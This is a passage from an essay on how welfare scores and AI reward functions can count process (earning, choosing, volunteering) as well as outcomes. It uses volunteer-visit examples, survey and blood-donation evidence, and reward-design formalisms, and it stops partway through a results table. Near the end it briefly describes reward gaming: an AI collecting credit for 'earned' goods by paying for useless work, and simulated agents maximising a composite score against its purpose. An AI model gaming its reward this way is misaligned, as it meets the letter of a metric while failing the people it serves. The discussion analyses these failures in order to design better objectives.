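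American charities often use a single hourly figure to value every kind of volunteering. Independent Sector's *Volunteers Strengthen Communities and the Economy* (2026) values an hour at $36.14 for 2025, based on the average pay of private-sector workers who aren't supervisors, plus benefits. An hour a doctor spends coaching children's baseball counts the same as an hour a retired lawyer spends giving legal advice.

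Suppose that ten volunteers visit twenty older people for a total of 1,000 hours a year. That is about two hours a week for each volunteer and one for each person they visit. A paid visitor would cost 15 an hour, so the visits are worth 15,000. The council then buys a machine that provides visits of the same quality for 2 an hour. Some studies also count volunteers' time as a cost, here at 8 an hour:

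| | Volunteers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the visits | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Cost of volunteers' time | 8,000 | 0 |
| Cost of running the machine | 0 | 2,000 |
| Net value | 7,000 | 13,000 |

The score shows no loss of service and a saving of 6,000. If the council treats the volunteers' time as free, the machine scores 2,000 worse, solely because of its running costs. Neither result depends on whether the volunteers loved the visits or dreaded them.

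The machine also lowers the apparent value of the volunteers' work. Once the machine is the cheapest substitute, an analyst could reasonably value their 1,000 hours at 2,000 instead of 15,000, even if they carried on as before.

The calculation leaves out several possible losses:

- The volunteers lose a reason to leave the house, the company of the other volunteers, and the knowledge that somebody is better off because they came.
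- The older people lose visitors who chose to come and might have become friends. They also lose a chance to give something back, if only by listening to a volunteer's troubles.
- The town loses ties between people who would not otherwise meet, and a group it could call on in a flood or when the machine breaks down.

Some studies try to include the benefit to volunteers. The Centre for Volunteering's *NSW State of Volunteering Report* (2025) estimates that replacing a year's volunteering in New South Wales would cost A$45.5 billion, and that volunteers gain A$98.7 billion in wellbeing and give up time worth A$16.1 billion. On these figures, if machines took over all the work, the time volunteers saved would be worth less than a fifth of the wellbeing they lost.

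However, the wellbeing figure is much less reliable than the others. It relies on an earlier survey that linked volunteering to life satisfaction 4.4 points higher on a 100-point scale, but happier people may be more likely to volunteer. The Centre for Volunteering leaves out benefits to the people helped because those benefits are harder to measure and could overlap with the benefits to volunteers.

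### What volunteers gain

Meier and Stutzer (2008), in *Is volunteering rewarding in itself?*, studied East Germans who had little choice about giving up volunteering, much as workers have little choice about losing their jobs when a plant closes. A German panel survey first interviewed East Germans after the Berlin Wall fell but before reunification, when volunteering there was still common. Much of the infrastructure that supported volunteering then collapsed, including sports clubs attached to firms.

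Meier and Stutzer compared people who lost their opportunities to volunteer with people whose volunteering didn't change. Life satisfaction changed less favorably among those who had lost the opportunity. This supports the view, which they trace to Aristotle, that helping others makes people happier.

This resembles the visiting example because the volunteers didn't decide to stop. But perhaps nothing replaced what the East German clubs had provided, and someone who coached at a works sports club probably played there too. Some volunteers may also have lost their jobs or colleagues when the firms closed, which is hard to adjust for fully.

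Most of the evidence on older volunteers comes from studies that follow people over time. Chan and colleagues report that benefits appear at one hour a week and that volunteering more than two hours adds little. The benefits are greater when people do a variety of activities and feel appreciated.

In a study of nearly 13,000 Americans over 50, Eric Kim and colleagues (2020) found that people who volunteered at least 100 hours a year were 44% less likely to die in the next four years than people who didn't volunteer. The volunteers also had a stronger sense of purpose, though there was no clear difference in life satisfaction.

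People often stop volunteering when their health begins to fail, and researchers can adjust only for the problems they know about. A 2013 review led by Caroline Jenkinson combined five studies that followed people over time and found a 22% lower risk of death among volunteers. Such studies also linked volunteering to better wellbeing, but the few experiments in the review didn't confirm this. It's plausible that volunteering has benefits, but the 44% is probably too high an estimate of its effect.

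If a couple of hours a week is enough, a machine could do half the visits and leave each of the ten volunteers with an hour a week, perhaps without much loss to them. Heavy unpaid care is different. According to Chan and colleagues, grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, but being a grandchild's main carer can increase stress and reduce wellbeing. A machine that did the laundry and the night feeds would probably be a relief to a main carer.

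### Helping by choice

Self-determination theory predicts that people benefit more from helping when they do it willingly. Netta Weinstein and Richard Ryan tested this in four studies published in 2010. In a diary study, people felt better on days when they had helped more willingly. In another study, participants divided $5 between themselves and someone else. Those who could decide how much to give were happier the more they gave, but this was not true of those who had no say in the amount. In the other two studies, which also looked at recipients, both helpers and recipients benefited more when the helper acted willingly.

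Studies of everyday life don't always find a link between helping and wellbeing. Rinner, Haller and colleagues questioned 90 couples over a week and found no overall association between the two, even when people helped someone close to them.

Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, studied how choice affects the brain's response to giving. They gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them while some of the money went to a food bank. Sometimes the women could decide whether to give, and sometimes the transfer was compulsory, like a tax. Even compulsory transfers activated brain areas involved in processing rewards, but voluntary ones activated them more. According to a summary by NIH (2007), the American medical research agency, women whose brains responded more to the food bank getting money than to getting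 it themselves gave nearly twice as often as the rest.

Harbaugh and colleagues distinguish pure altruism from "warm glow". A pure altruist is pleased when people get help, whoever provides it, while the warm glow comes only from one's own voluntary gifts. If a machine takes over a volunteer's visits, a pure altruist should be delighted and spend the time on something else, but someone who visited for the warm glow has lost something. The brain scans suggest that people can have both motives. They don't show how much either one matters, because the study was small and activity in a reward area of the brain doesn't measure how well someone's life is going.

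A government might respond to the loss of jobs by making community service compulsory. A 1999 paper by Arthur Stukas, Mark Snyder and Gil Clary gives some reason for caution. They followed students who had to volunteer to graduate. Students who had volunteered more in the past generally intended to do more in future, but this was not true of those who felt most controlled by the requirement.

Stukas and his co-authors then ran an experiment in which some students had to help and others could choose whether to. Compulsion made students who had said they were unlikely to volunteer freely less inclined to volunteer in future, but had little effect on those already inclined to. A compulsory scheme may therefore put off the people it would bring in, although the study measured students' intentions, not what they later did.

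### Whether recipients care who helps

Older people may also value a visit more if the visitor wanted to come. In *Attributing autonomous versus introjected motivation to helpers*, Weinstein, Cody DeHaan and Ryan found that recipients felt closer and more grateful to people who had helped willingly than to those who had helped under pressure. The difference in gratitude remained after the researchers adjusted for how much empathy the helper seemed to have and how much the helper had given up to help.

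Those studies compared people with other people. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing a volunteer with a machine that gives the same help, in nine experiments with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received a reply. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to a human. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Suspecting that the human had used AI lowered their ratings. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed care or shared feeling.

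Because AI wrote all the replies, differences in quality can't explain the result. But in practice, machine help may be better than human help. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that messages from AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans, although people felt less heard when they knew a message came from AI. An older person might therefore prefer a volunteer to an equally good machine, but still get more comfort from an excellent machine than from an awkward volunteer.

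These experiments used short written exchanges, so they can't show how people would feel after a year of visits. People may get used to machine company or tire of it. The source of help probably also matters less for practical jobs such as clearing gutters, where few people want empathy. Some would rather not owe a neighbour a favour, and many would prefer a machine to a volunteer for help with bathing.

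The results also depend on what recipients believe. A council could probably make its machine's letters more comforting by claiming that volunteers had written them. The recipients would then be like the household whose helpful neighbours are secretly on the council's payroll, and the deception would score higher than the truth in a survey of their feelings.

Willing help may also benefit the wider community. *Perception of helpers autonomous motivation increases recipients* concludes from four studies that people become more willing to help others after receiving help from someone who chose to give it. Two of the studies used imagined situations and another relied on memories, so it is uncertain how often this happens in everyday life.

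### Titmuss and the gift of blood

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where people gave blood without pay, with the United States, where blood banks bought some of their supply. He argued that paying for blood discouraged people from giving it and made the supply less safe, because sellers who needed the money had a reason to hide illnesses such as hepatitis. He also thought that being able to give to strangers was important in itself, and that social policy should protect that opportunity.

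The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a market doesn't take this opportunity away. People who want to give blood can still give it, and others gain the option of selling. The philosopher Peter Singer defended Titmuss, arguing that once hospitals can buy blood, a donor no longer gives something that money can't provide, but merely saves somebody money. By the same reasoning, a volunteer's hour is a smaller gift once the council can get an equivalent visit for 2.

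Most evidence on payment goes against Titmuss, but a Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) partly supports him. They invited students to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, but only 30% agreed when offered about $7. When women could give the money to charity, 53% agreed. Payment had no significant effect on men.

But in a 2013 review of studies of actual donations, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that 18 of 19 incentives increased the supply of blood. Screening has also weakened the argument about safety. Titmuss seems to have been largely wrong about how payment affects supply, at least for the modest rewards in these studies, but his claim that people should have opportunities to give doesn't depend on that.

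Arrow's objection is less convincing when applied to machines. Blood from an unpaid donor can still save a life after other people start selling theirs. But if a factory could make unlimited safe blood, hospitals would not need donors, and taking blood from people who still wanted to give would only create extra work for nurses.

### Being useful without keeping others in need

The most serious objection to counting what volunteers gain is that the metric could then give higher scores to outcomes that leave people in need. It would be wrong to close the factory so that donors could feel useful, because people who need blood, like people who are lonely, don't exist to give others a sense of purpose.

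Suppose that visiring raises each of the ten volunteers' life satisfaction by 0.3 points, for a total of 3, and that the machine would raise the satisfaction of each of five older people on a waiting list by 0.5, for a total of 2.5. Suppose also that the twenty people who already have visits would be equally satisfied with either, and that the council has to choose between the machine and the volunteers. If the gains are simply added up, keeping the volunteers scores higher, even though it leaves five people lonely. Giving more weight to people who are badly off could reverse this result, but with enough volunteers, leaving people lonely could still score higher. Someone who rejects that conclusion needs a rule that meeting basic needs comes first.

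In most cases, the council doesn't have to choose. It can send the machine to the people on the waiting list and let the other twenty decide whether they want a volunteer, the machine or both. If a volunteer is ill, the machine can fill in. Nobody goes without company, and the volunteers still have people to visit.

The volunteers are then in a similar position to climbers with a helicopter waiting, since someone would visit the older people anyway. Their help still makes a difference if the older people value having a human visitor. If they don't mind whether the visitor is human, the volunteers add little, and keeping the scheme going for the volunteers' sake would be close to running a pretend office.

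Volunteers might not benefit much from such a scheme either, at least once they realised what it was. PsyPost's *New study identifies key factors that enhance the positive impact of helping* reports on a diary study in which helping didn't improve wellbeing if the help was ineffective, the recipient was ungrateful or the helper had little autonomy. The results are correlations, but they suggest a council can't preserve the benefits of volunteering just by filling people's time with tasks.

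*The Benefits of Benevolence* (2016), by Frank Martela and Ryan, gives some reason to doubt that former volunteers could replace helping with just any pastime. They found evidence that a sense of being able to do good for others improves wellbeing both in itself and by meeting the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Playing the cello in an orchestra might give a former volunteer freedom, skill and company, but not the feeling of having helped. The studies relied on self-reports, so the separate effect of doing good is uncertain.

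People can also be useful to each other when nobody is in distress. A choir needs tenors, a football team needs opponents, and a teenager may want to learn carpentry from someone who did it for forty years. Machines could fill some of these roles, but people often want another person in them. The older people in the example could also help others, perhaps by teaching or minding a neighbour's child. An outcome-only score might record the carpentry lessons as a service that a machine could provide more cheaply, but for both people the point is partly that the older one has something to pass on.

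Even if every older person is free to choose a volunteer, the visiting scheme may close when enough of them choose the machine. Volunteers would then lose their roles with people who still wanted them. Keeping the scheme open costs money, because someone has to recruit and check volunteers and match them with people who want visits. In New South Wales, organisations spend about A$4.80 for each hour of formal volunteering, roughly half of it on staff. At 4.80 an hour, the scheme would cost 4,800 a year, compared with 2,000 for the machine. An official who scored only the visits would close the scheme to save 2,800, or 280 for each volunteer.

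## Ways to put process into a welfare score

The official who closed the visiting scheme to save 2,800 used a score that could not count what the volunteers gained from taking part. There are at least five ways to include such benefits in a score. In the formulas below, c is what a household consumes, s is the source of those goods, and u(c) is the wellbeing that the goods themselves provide.

| Design | Score |
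|---|---|
| Measure wellbeing more fully | L(c, s, z) |
| Add a term for process | u(c) + p(s) |
| Multiply by a weight for the source | w(s)u(c) |
| Score the options open to people | V(O) |
| Set a minimum standard | u(c), provided that p(s) ≥ m |

### Measuring wellbeing more fully

The most cautious change is to keep scoring outcomes but replace consumption with a measure of how people's lives are going. In the first formula, L is life satisfaction and z is everything else that affects it, such as health and friends. The source of goods affects the score only as much as it changes the life satisfaction people report.

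The British government already appraises some policies this way. Its unit is the WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. HM Treasury's 2021 *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* contains the rules. The recommended value of a WELLBY is £13,000, with low and high values of £10,000 and £16,000, according to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*.

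The official figure is still £13,000. The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) shows that when an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury planned to update the guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the 2021 text and did not announce a replacement. The latest revision of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the government's main appraisal manual, came in October 2026 and concerned discounting. Some analysts use higher values. State of Life, the consultancy that published *Social impact made simpler* (2024), adjusts the figure for inflation and gets £15,300, but that is its own calculation.

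The Treasury had to construct this price because life satisfaction has no market price. Its *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* sets the low value to match, as far as possible, what the government already pays for a year of healthy life. The high value comes from research on what people would pay to be more satisfied. The conversion is linear, so a point is worth £13,000 whether someone moves from 2 to 3 or from 8 to 9, and a tenth of a point is worth £1,300.

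The WELLBY can change the official's choice between subsidising a job for the household and paying it cash, without the official having to decide whether earning is good in itself. Suppose the subsidy costs £2,000 more than the cash, taking the earlier sums as pounds, and the job would leave one adult 0.4 points more satisfied than the cash would. That gain is worth 0.4 × £13,000 = £5,200 a year, so the subsidy now wins by £3,200. It would win with any gain above about 0.15 points.

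This design still misses anything that people don't notice, as in the pretend office. It also fails if the official has to predict life satisfaction from income alone, because s then drops out of the formula.

### Adding a term for process

The second design gives credit for process directly. If p(s) is 0.2 points for earned goods and zero for everything else, the earning household scores 0.2 points more than the cash household, however either household feels. The credit is the same for rich and poor, and it doesn't affect how much good another meal does, which depends only on how much the household already has.

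Someone has to choose the size of p, and if officials impose the credit, it faces Kaplow and Shavell's objection that it can favour a policy that is worse for everyone. Adding a separate term for process also risks double counting, because the score may already include the effects of process.

Suppose the official who valued the job at £5,200 adds £4,000 because earning gives people pride and standing, bringing the total to £9,200. But pride and standing were part of why the worker was 0.4 points more satisfied, so the official has counted them twice. If the subsidy cost £7,000 more than the cash, this mistake would change the decision.

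The same £4,000 could be a sensible correction in an appraisal where the official had predicted life satisfaction from income alone, because that prediction would leave out pride. So the official has to know how L was obtained before choosing p, since p should cover only what L leaves out.

Income can also be counted twice. For example, a job might raise someone's income by £5,000 and their life satisfaction by 0.5 points. The half-point is worth £6,500, which already includes any benefit from the extra income, so adding the £5,000 would count that benefit again.

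Sen holds that freedom matters even when nobody feels its absence. Someone who agrees can add a term for this value to measured life satisfaction without double counting, because the survey can't measure value that nobody feels. But for the same reason, the survey can't help set the size of the term.

### What it would take to make people quit

Researchers can ask people to put a price on the part of process they care about. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. More in Common did the polling, with support from Google DeepMind. Jacobs asked respondents who were working what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their jobs, in steps of 10% of their salary up to 120%.

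Suppose the lowest amount someone would accept is a fraction r of their salary. Leaving with that income is then as good, in their view, as staying with the full salary and everything else the job involves, pleasant or unpleasant. If V is the value of everything else, then:

salary + V = r × salary, so V = (r − 1) × salary

V is the job's net non-monetary value. For someone who earns 40,000 and would leave the job for 80% of that, r is 0.8 and V is −8,000. This person finds that the job's drawbacks outweigh its attractions by 8,000 a year. For someone with the same earnings who refuses even 120%, V is more than 8,000, but the survey can't show how much more.

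A majority would leave their job if offered their current salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. This share hardly varied with income, at 21% of low earners, 18% of middle earners and 22% of high earners. It was 21% among white-collar workers and 17% among blue-collar workers, so attachment to a job is not limited to people who work in offices.

Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most about their jobs. A third were "intrinsic" workers, who valued purpose, learning or contributing to society. Pay and benefits came first for 26%, community for 23% and status for 17%. The median intrinsic worker wanted 80% of their salary to leave, and the median worker motivated by pay wanted 70%. On a salary of 40,000, V would be −8,000 for the first and −12,000 for the second.

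Much of that gap disappeared when Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation, country and other characteristics. Intrinsic workers then wanted only about 2 percentage points more on average. The difference rises to 5 or 6 points after accounting for the nearly one in four intrinsic workers who refused every offer. People's reasons for working seem to be a better guide to whether they will refuse altogether than to the price they would accept.

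If people cared only about the goods they could buy, everyone would be indifferent between staying and leaving at exactly 100%. Someone who would leave for 80% cares about something besides money, as does someone who refuses 120%. An outcome-only score undervalues leaving for the first person and overvalues it for the second, so the majority's willingness to leave doesn't show that outcome-only scores are right.

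The majority's answer also doesn't show that jobs provide nothing but pay, because V is a net figure. Suppose the person with a V of −8,000 works 1,600 hours a year and values free time at 10 an hour. The job then takes up 16,000 worth of free time, so its company, purpose and other benefits must be worth 8,000. This person would lose those benefits by leaving but would still be better off. In the survey, 81% of respondents said they were satisfied with their jobs, so many people must be both satisfied and willing to leave.

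The answers also depend on the offer. Respondents imagined choosing to leave, and Chan and colleagues found that this choice matters, so the same 80% might feel much worse to someone replaced by an AI system. A guaranteed income is also safer than most salaries, which may lower r for reasons unrelated to the work. People can also misjudge what they would do with their time, as the villagers of Marienthal found.

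Lottery winners who stay in their jobs keep both the salary and the prize, while the people in Jacobs's survey had to give up one income to get the other. The evidence that most winners keep working therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the survey.

People might be able to replace some of what they would lose. Workers who valued their jobs for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something similar if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their current job. If they actually did, V would overstate their long-run loss.

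An official could use V to set p(s), though V would cover the whole job and not just the fact that the income was earned. The official would also have to leave out any separate value for free time, because V already includes it.

### Multiplying by the source

A metric could multiply the wellbeing from goods by a weight that depends on their source, instead of adding a credit. Feldman's adjustment for desert does much the same with pleasure. Multiplying may seem more natural, because if an earned dinner is better than a free one, the difference is perhaps greater when the dinners are large.

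Weighting welfare by process causes problems when people are hungry. Suppose a family earns 5,000 a year, which isn't enough to eat properly. Let u(c) be the natural logarithm of c, and let the weight be 1 if the family earned everything it has, falling towards 0.8 as the share it received for free rises. The family starts with a score of ln 5,000 = 8.52.

A charity then gives the family food worth 1,000. Its consumption rises to 6,000, and ln 6,000 is 8.70. But a sixth of its goods are now free, so the weight falls to 0.967 and the score to 8.41. The metric therefore rates a hungry family as worse off after it receives food. This happens because the multiplier reduces the wellbeing counted from everything the family has, including the 5,000 it earned, and that reduction is larger than the gain from the food.

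If the analyst had recorded consumption in thousands, the score would have gone up instead, from ln 5 = 1.61 to 0.967 × ln 6 = 1.73, with no change in the family's circumstances. Changing the units adds a constant to every value of u(c). This is normally harmless because the differences between households stay the same, but the constant matters once a metric multiplies u(c). In thousands, a person with only 500 a year has a negative u(c), −0.69, and a weight of 0.8 raises it to −0.55. This person would therefore score higher for having received the 500 than for having earned it.

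Fixing the zero point carefully, for instance at a life that is neither good nor bad, would make the scale less arbitrary, but the multiplier could still direct help to the wrong people. Suppose the official can give 100 either as food to a family living on 5,000 of aid or as a wage supplement to a working family with 5,500. The food would add 0.0198 to u(c) and the supplement 0.0180. With a weight of 0.8, the food counts for 0.0158, so the supplement scores higher and the poorer family doesn't get the food.

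An added term works better for the charity's food. If the credit is 0.2 times the share of its goods that a family earned, accepting the food lowers the credit by 0.03 and raises u(c) by 0.18, so the total rises in either unit. A large enough credit could still make help look harmful, but the analyst can see how large it is. With a multiplier, the size of the penalty depends on the choice of zero, which the analyst may never have thought about.

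### Scoring the options open to people

The fourth design scores O, the set of lives a household could really lead, rather than the life it ends up leading. Foster's survey shows how hard it is to rank sets of options in general. A workable version lists what the household might turn out to want, finds the best option in O for each case, and averages the values of those options, weighted by how likely each case is.

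Differences between people are a reason to do this even if freedom has no value in itself. Suppose a firm pays 100 workers 40,000 each, and V is −8,000 for 80 of them and 12,000 for the other 20. If AI replaces everyone and a fund pays them their old salaries, the 80 gain 640,000 in total and the 20 lose 240,000. The net gain is 400,000, so replacing everyone looks like a good idea.

If each worker can choose between the job and the payment, the 80 leave, the 20 stay and the gain is 640,000. An official who applied the average V of −4,000 to everyone would miss this better plan. Keeping the 20 jobs would outweigh the advantage only if it cost more than 12,000 per worker.

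The main difficulty is data, because surveys record the jobs people have rather than the jobs they could get, and an option that exists on paper may be useless to someone who can't afford the bus fare. The score can also be too high. A household that lost its 40,000 to a fraudster had excellent options at the start of the year but no food at the end. This version also misses Sen's complaint about the perfect planner, who would supply whatever the household came to want.

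### Keeping process out of the total

An official can also avoid putting process and outcomes on one scale, most simply by reporting them side by side. The delivery household would then appear as "40,000 of goods, none of them chosen", and readers could apply their own weights. But when one policy provides more goods and another more choice, the report doesn't rank them, so whoever makes the decision still has to weigh goods against choice, perhaps without saying how.

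A minimum standard does give a ranking. A government might require that every household receiving deliveries be able to switch to cash, and then choose the policy with the best outcomes among those that comply. This suits things that people regard as rights, because a very efficient delivery system can't make up for failing the requirement by providing a few more goods.

But a strict minimum rules out any policy that falls short of it, however large the benefits. If the choice is between deliveries worth 60,000 with no cash option and 20,000 in cash, the government must choose the cash, even if every household would prefer the deliveries. Once a policy meets the standard, further improvements in process don't raise its score.

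Minimum standards can also conflict. Manski (2025) complains in *What is the General Welfare?* that philosophers who put principles ahead of consequences seldom explain which principle comes first when two of them clash. In a famine, the shops may be empty, so honouring a household's right to cash would violate its right to enough food. A government with both standards needs to decide in advance that food comes first.

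### Recent proposals

Process can be assessed separately from welfare. *Economic Policy for AGI*, by Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026), assesses eleven policies for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI) under four headings: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. Because agency has its own heading, readers can see when a policy does well on income but badly on control. The separate headings don't settle how much welfare a government should give up for more agency.

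A Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluates 24 labour, welfare and tax policies with an automated multi-agent method. It recommends a strategy built around a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and gradually withdraws the money as people earn more. Automation makes it easier to compare many policies across possible futures, but we can't tell whether the criteria were right by running more comparisons.

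Other proposals combine several components and try to stop gains in one from hiding losses in another. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) multiplies scores for agency, wellbeing and economic stability. The product is zero if any component is zero, which is meant to ensure that all three are adequate. Above zero, however, a high score on one component can still make up for low scores on the others. A society with scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.225, which is higher than the 0.216 for a society with 0.6 on all three.

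In Kandasamy's simulation, software agents that learned by trial and error to maximise the score found a solution dominated by the wellbeing component, with a lot of automation and little redistribution. This satisfied the formula but not its purpose. Kandasamy concludes that the score, although designed to protect each component, needs a separately enforced minimum for redistribution.

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) builds in such safeguards from the start. Its "flourishing metrics" cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and gains in one dimension can't offset unacceptable losses in another. It also proposes a "return on flourishing", which compares the improvement a policy or AI system causes with its costs and risks.

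Ruan and colleagues include agency in their definition of flourishing, but none of their six dimensions covers who makes the decisions. Unless the people who apply the framework add an indicator for choice, a contented delivery household could score well on all six. Ruan and colleagues haven't calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and they say it isn't ready to serve as an AI system's reward function.

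Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, includes process in each person's welfare, W(x, r, s), where x is what the person consumes, r is the rights that bear on their autonomy and s is the institutions around them. Perrier gives two reasons for including rights and institutions. One is that people benefit less from goods they were manipulated into wanting, which suggests something like a multiplier. The other is that people value autonomy for its own sake, which suggests an added term instead.

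The general formula allows for both but provides no numbers. Perrier's main result is that a market in which people can also trade some of these rights is efficient under certain conditions. But the comparison holds institutions fixed, and replacing wages with AI deliveries would change them. An official could use W to compare the two worlds only after deciding how much each right and institution is worth.

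Manski would look to the public for those values. Economists usually assume that people care only about what happens to themselves. In the standard theory of income tax, for example, people differ in how much they can earn but have the same preferences about consumption and leisure. Manski thinks people may also care about how others fare, about their own and other people's actions, and about how society combines everyone's preferences. He also warns that economists sometimes choose a welfare function because it supports the policy they already favour. p(s) could easily be chosen for the same reason.

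If residents supply the values, each can have a different p(s). Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 would set the credit for earning at 0.4 and the other 40 would set it at −0.1. The average is 0.2, but it would be a mistake to apply it to everyone, since no resident holds that view. Because these credits come from what residents want for their own lives, they are part of welfare in Kaplow and Shavell's broad sense, and the objection to credits that officials impose doesn't apply.

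People's preferences about their neighbours are harder to handle. If half the town dislikes anyone living on cash, counting that dislike lowers the score of a policy that pays the cash household, even if the household is happy. Counting preferences about the method itself is also circular. If some residents want to add up everyone's wellbeing and others want to put the worst off first, the town needs a method for combining those preferences too.

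### Scoring the four households

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how much depends on the design. Suppose that the 40,000 bundle provides 7.0 points of wellbeing in every household, and that an analyst makes the following assumptions:

- **Fuller wellbeing:** Measured life satisfaction is 7.4 in the earning household, 7.0 in the cash household, 6.9 in the delivery household and 7.5 in the neighbours' household.
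- **Added term:** A household gets up to 0.2 points for each of three things, in proportion to the share of its bundle that it earned, that it chose, and that people gave it freely. The neighbours' household earned and chose 85% of its bundle and received the other 15% as gifts.
- **Multiplier:** The weight starts at 0.90 and rises by up to 0.05 for each of the same three things.
- **Options:** There is a 70% chance that the household's wants stay the same, a 20% chance that it comes to want different goods, and a 10% chance that it wants to start or stop working. It gets 7 points if it can have what it wants and 5 if it can't. Jobs are available, but working households have no fund to fall back on. The neighbours' household gets 6.7 if it wants different goods, because it can't exchange the volunteers' help for something else.
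- **Minimum standard:** The household must have chosen at least half of its goods.

| Household | Outcome-only | Fuller wellbeing | Added term | Multiplier | Options | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning | 7.00 | 7.40 | 7.40 | 7.00 | 6.80 | 7.00 |
| Cash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.20 | 6.65 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Delivery | 7.00 | 6.90 | 7.00 | 6.30 | 6.60 | Fails |
| Neighbours' | 7.00 | 7.50 | 7.37 | 6.95 | 6.74 | 7.00 |

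All five designs break the four-way tie, but they don't all put the same household first. The neighbours' household comes first on fuller wellbeing because its members enjoy the company. It comes second with the added term and the multiplier, since those designs count how it got its goods but not how that feels. It comes third on options because it can neither stop working nor redirect the volunteers.

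The cash household's rank changes the most. It is third on the first three designs but first on options, because it could take a job if it wanted one, whereas the earning household can't afford to quit. If AI had taken all the jobs, the cash household's options score would drop to 6.80, the same as that of a household still in work.

The added term and the multiplier rank the households in the same order, as they always will when everyone has the same goods and both designs reward the same things. The rankings can differ when the amounts differ. Suppose the cash household gets 50,000 instead of 40,000, raising its wellbeing from goods to 7.22. It then scores 7.42 with the added term, which puts it above the earning household, but 6.86 with the multiplier, which leaves it below.

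Many of these rankings depend on small judgements. For example, there is little evidence that earning matters apart from working, so an analyst might drop the credit for earned goods and keep the other two. With the added term, the earning, cash and neighbours' households would then tie at 7.20, and only the delivery household would score lower.

The delivery household ranks last on every measure, but its rank on fuller wellbeing depends on a guess that its members miss choosing their own goods. If they were glad not to have to shop and reported 7.1, they would overtake the cash household on that measure. None of the other scores would change, because those designs count having a choice as good for people.

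## Ways to put process into an AI system's objective and tests

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the system's behaviour a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A reward that depends only on what people end up with can lead a system to take over a family's shopping or steer people away from earning.

Suppose an AI system can get a household its 40,000 bundle in two ways. It can help someone in the household find a job, so that the household buys the goods with its wages, or deliver the goods itself. The reward is 10 if the bundle is in the house at the end of the year and 0 if it isn't. Delivery always works, so its reward is always 10. The job search works nine times out of ten, so its average reward is 9, and training favours delivery. Changing the 10 to another number doesn't help, because the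 program calculates the reward from the final state of the house, which is the same whether the household buys the goods or the system delivers them.

The developers can fix this by calculating the reward from the whole history of the year. They can also add the source of the goods to the description of the house, so that "full larder, earned" and "full larder, delivered" are different states. With 2 extra points for earned goods, the job search scores 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 on average and beats delivery. Adding the source to the state suits standard training methods, but the number of states grows quickly. Ten kinds of goods that can each come from four sources give more than a million combinations.

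Another approach is to reward steps along the way, for instance with a point each time the household decides something for itself. Researchers call a reward Markov if it depends only on the current situation and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can capture some aims. To follow one of their examples, suppose the developers are equally happy with any year in which the household decides where it lives, what it eats, or both. Deciding both must then score the same as deciding only on housing, so who decides on food can't affect the score. By the same reasoning, who decides on housing can't affect it either. A year in which the AI system decides both therefore gets the top score too.

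The developers could avoid this by accepting unequal scores, such as one point per decision. Otherwise the system needs a record of whether the household has decided anything yet. A reward machine keeps such a record by tracking a few facts about the past, and it adjusts the reward based on them.

Average rates of consultation can hide the difference that such a record reveals. Suppose two AI assistants each make a large purchase in two successive weeks. Both toss a coin in the first week to decide whether to consult the household. In the second week, the first assistant repeats its choice and the second does the opposite. Each assistant has a 50% chance of consulting the household in any given week, but the second always consults it once, while the first has a 50% chance of never consulting it. A reward machine that gives 1 point for at least one consultation over the two weeks would therefore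 give the first assistant an average score of 0.5 and the second a score of 1. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the general result that a reward machine can separate two ways of behaving even if they produce every situation and action equally often.

A history-based reward still relies on accurate records. A system that gets 2 extra points for earned goods could collect them by paying the household for useless work. Some researchers avoid labels such as "earned" and reward AI systems for what people can bring about.

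### Empowerment

The best-known measure of this kind is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next:

E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is the person's action, S′ is the future state, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose between actions. If a household can order any of four dinners and always gets what it orders, its empowerment over dinner is 2 bits. If the supplier ignores half the orders and sends one of the four dinners at random instead, the household's empowerment drops to about 0.45 bits. The delivery household has no empowerment over dinner, because nothing it does affects what arrives.

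In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used empowerment to train assistants that don't know what a person wants. In their example, heavy objects block a person's way down a hallway. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could clear a path and let them walk. Both get the person there, but clearing the path also lets them go somewhere else.

In their simulation, a simple program played a person trying to reach a square on a grid, with heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. One version guessed the goal from the person's movements and the other increased the person's empowerment. When blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, the results were:

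| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
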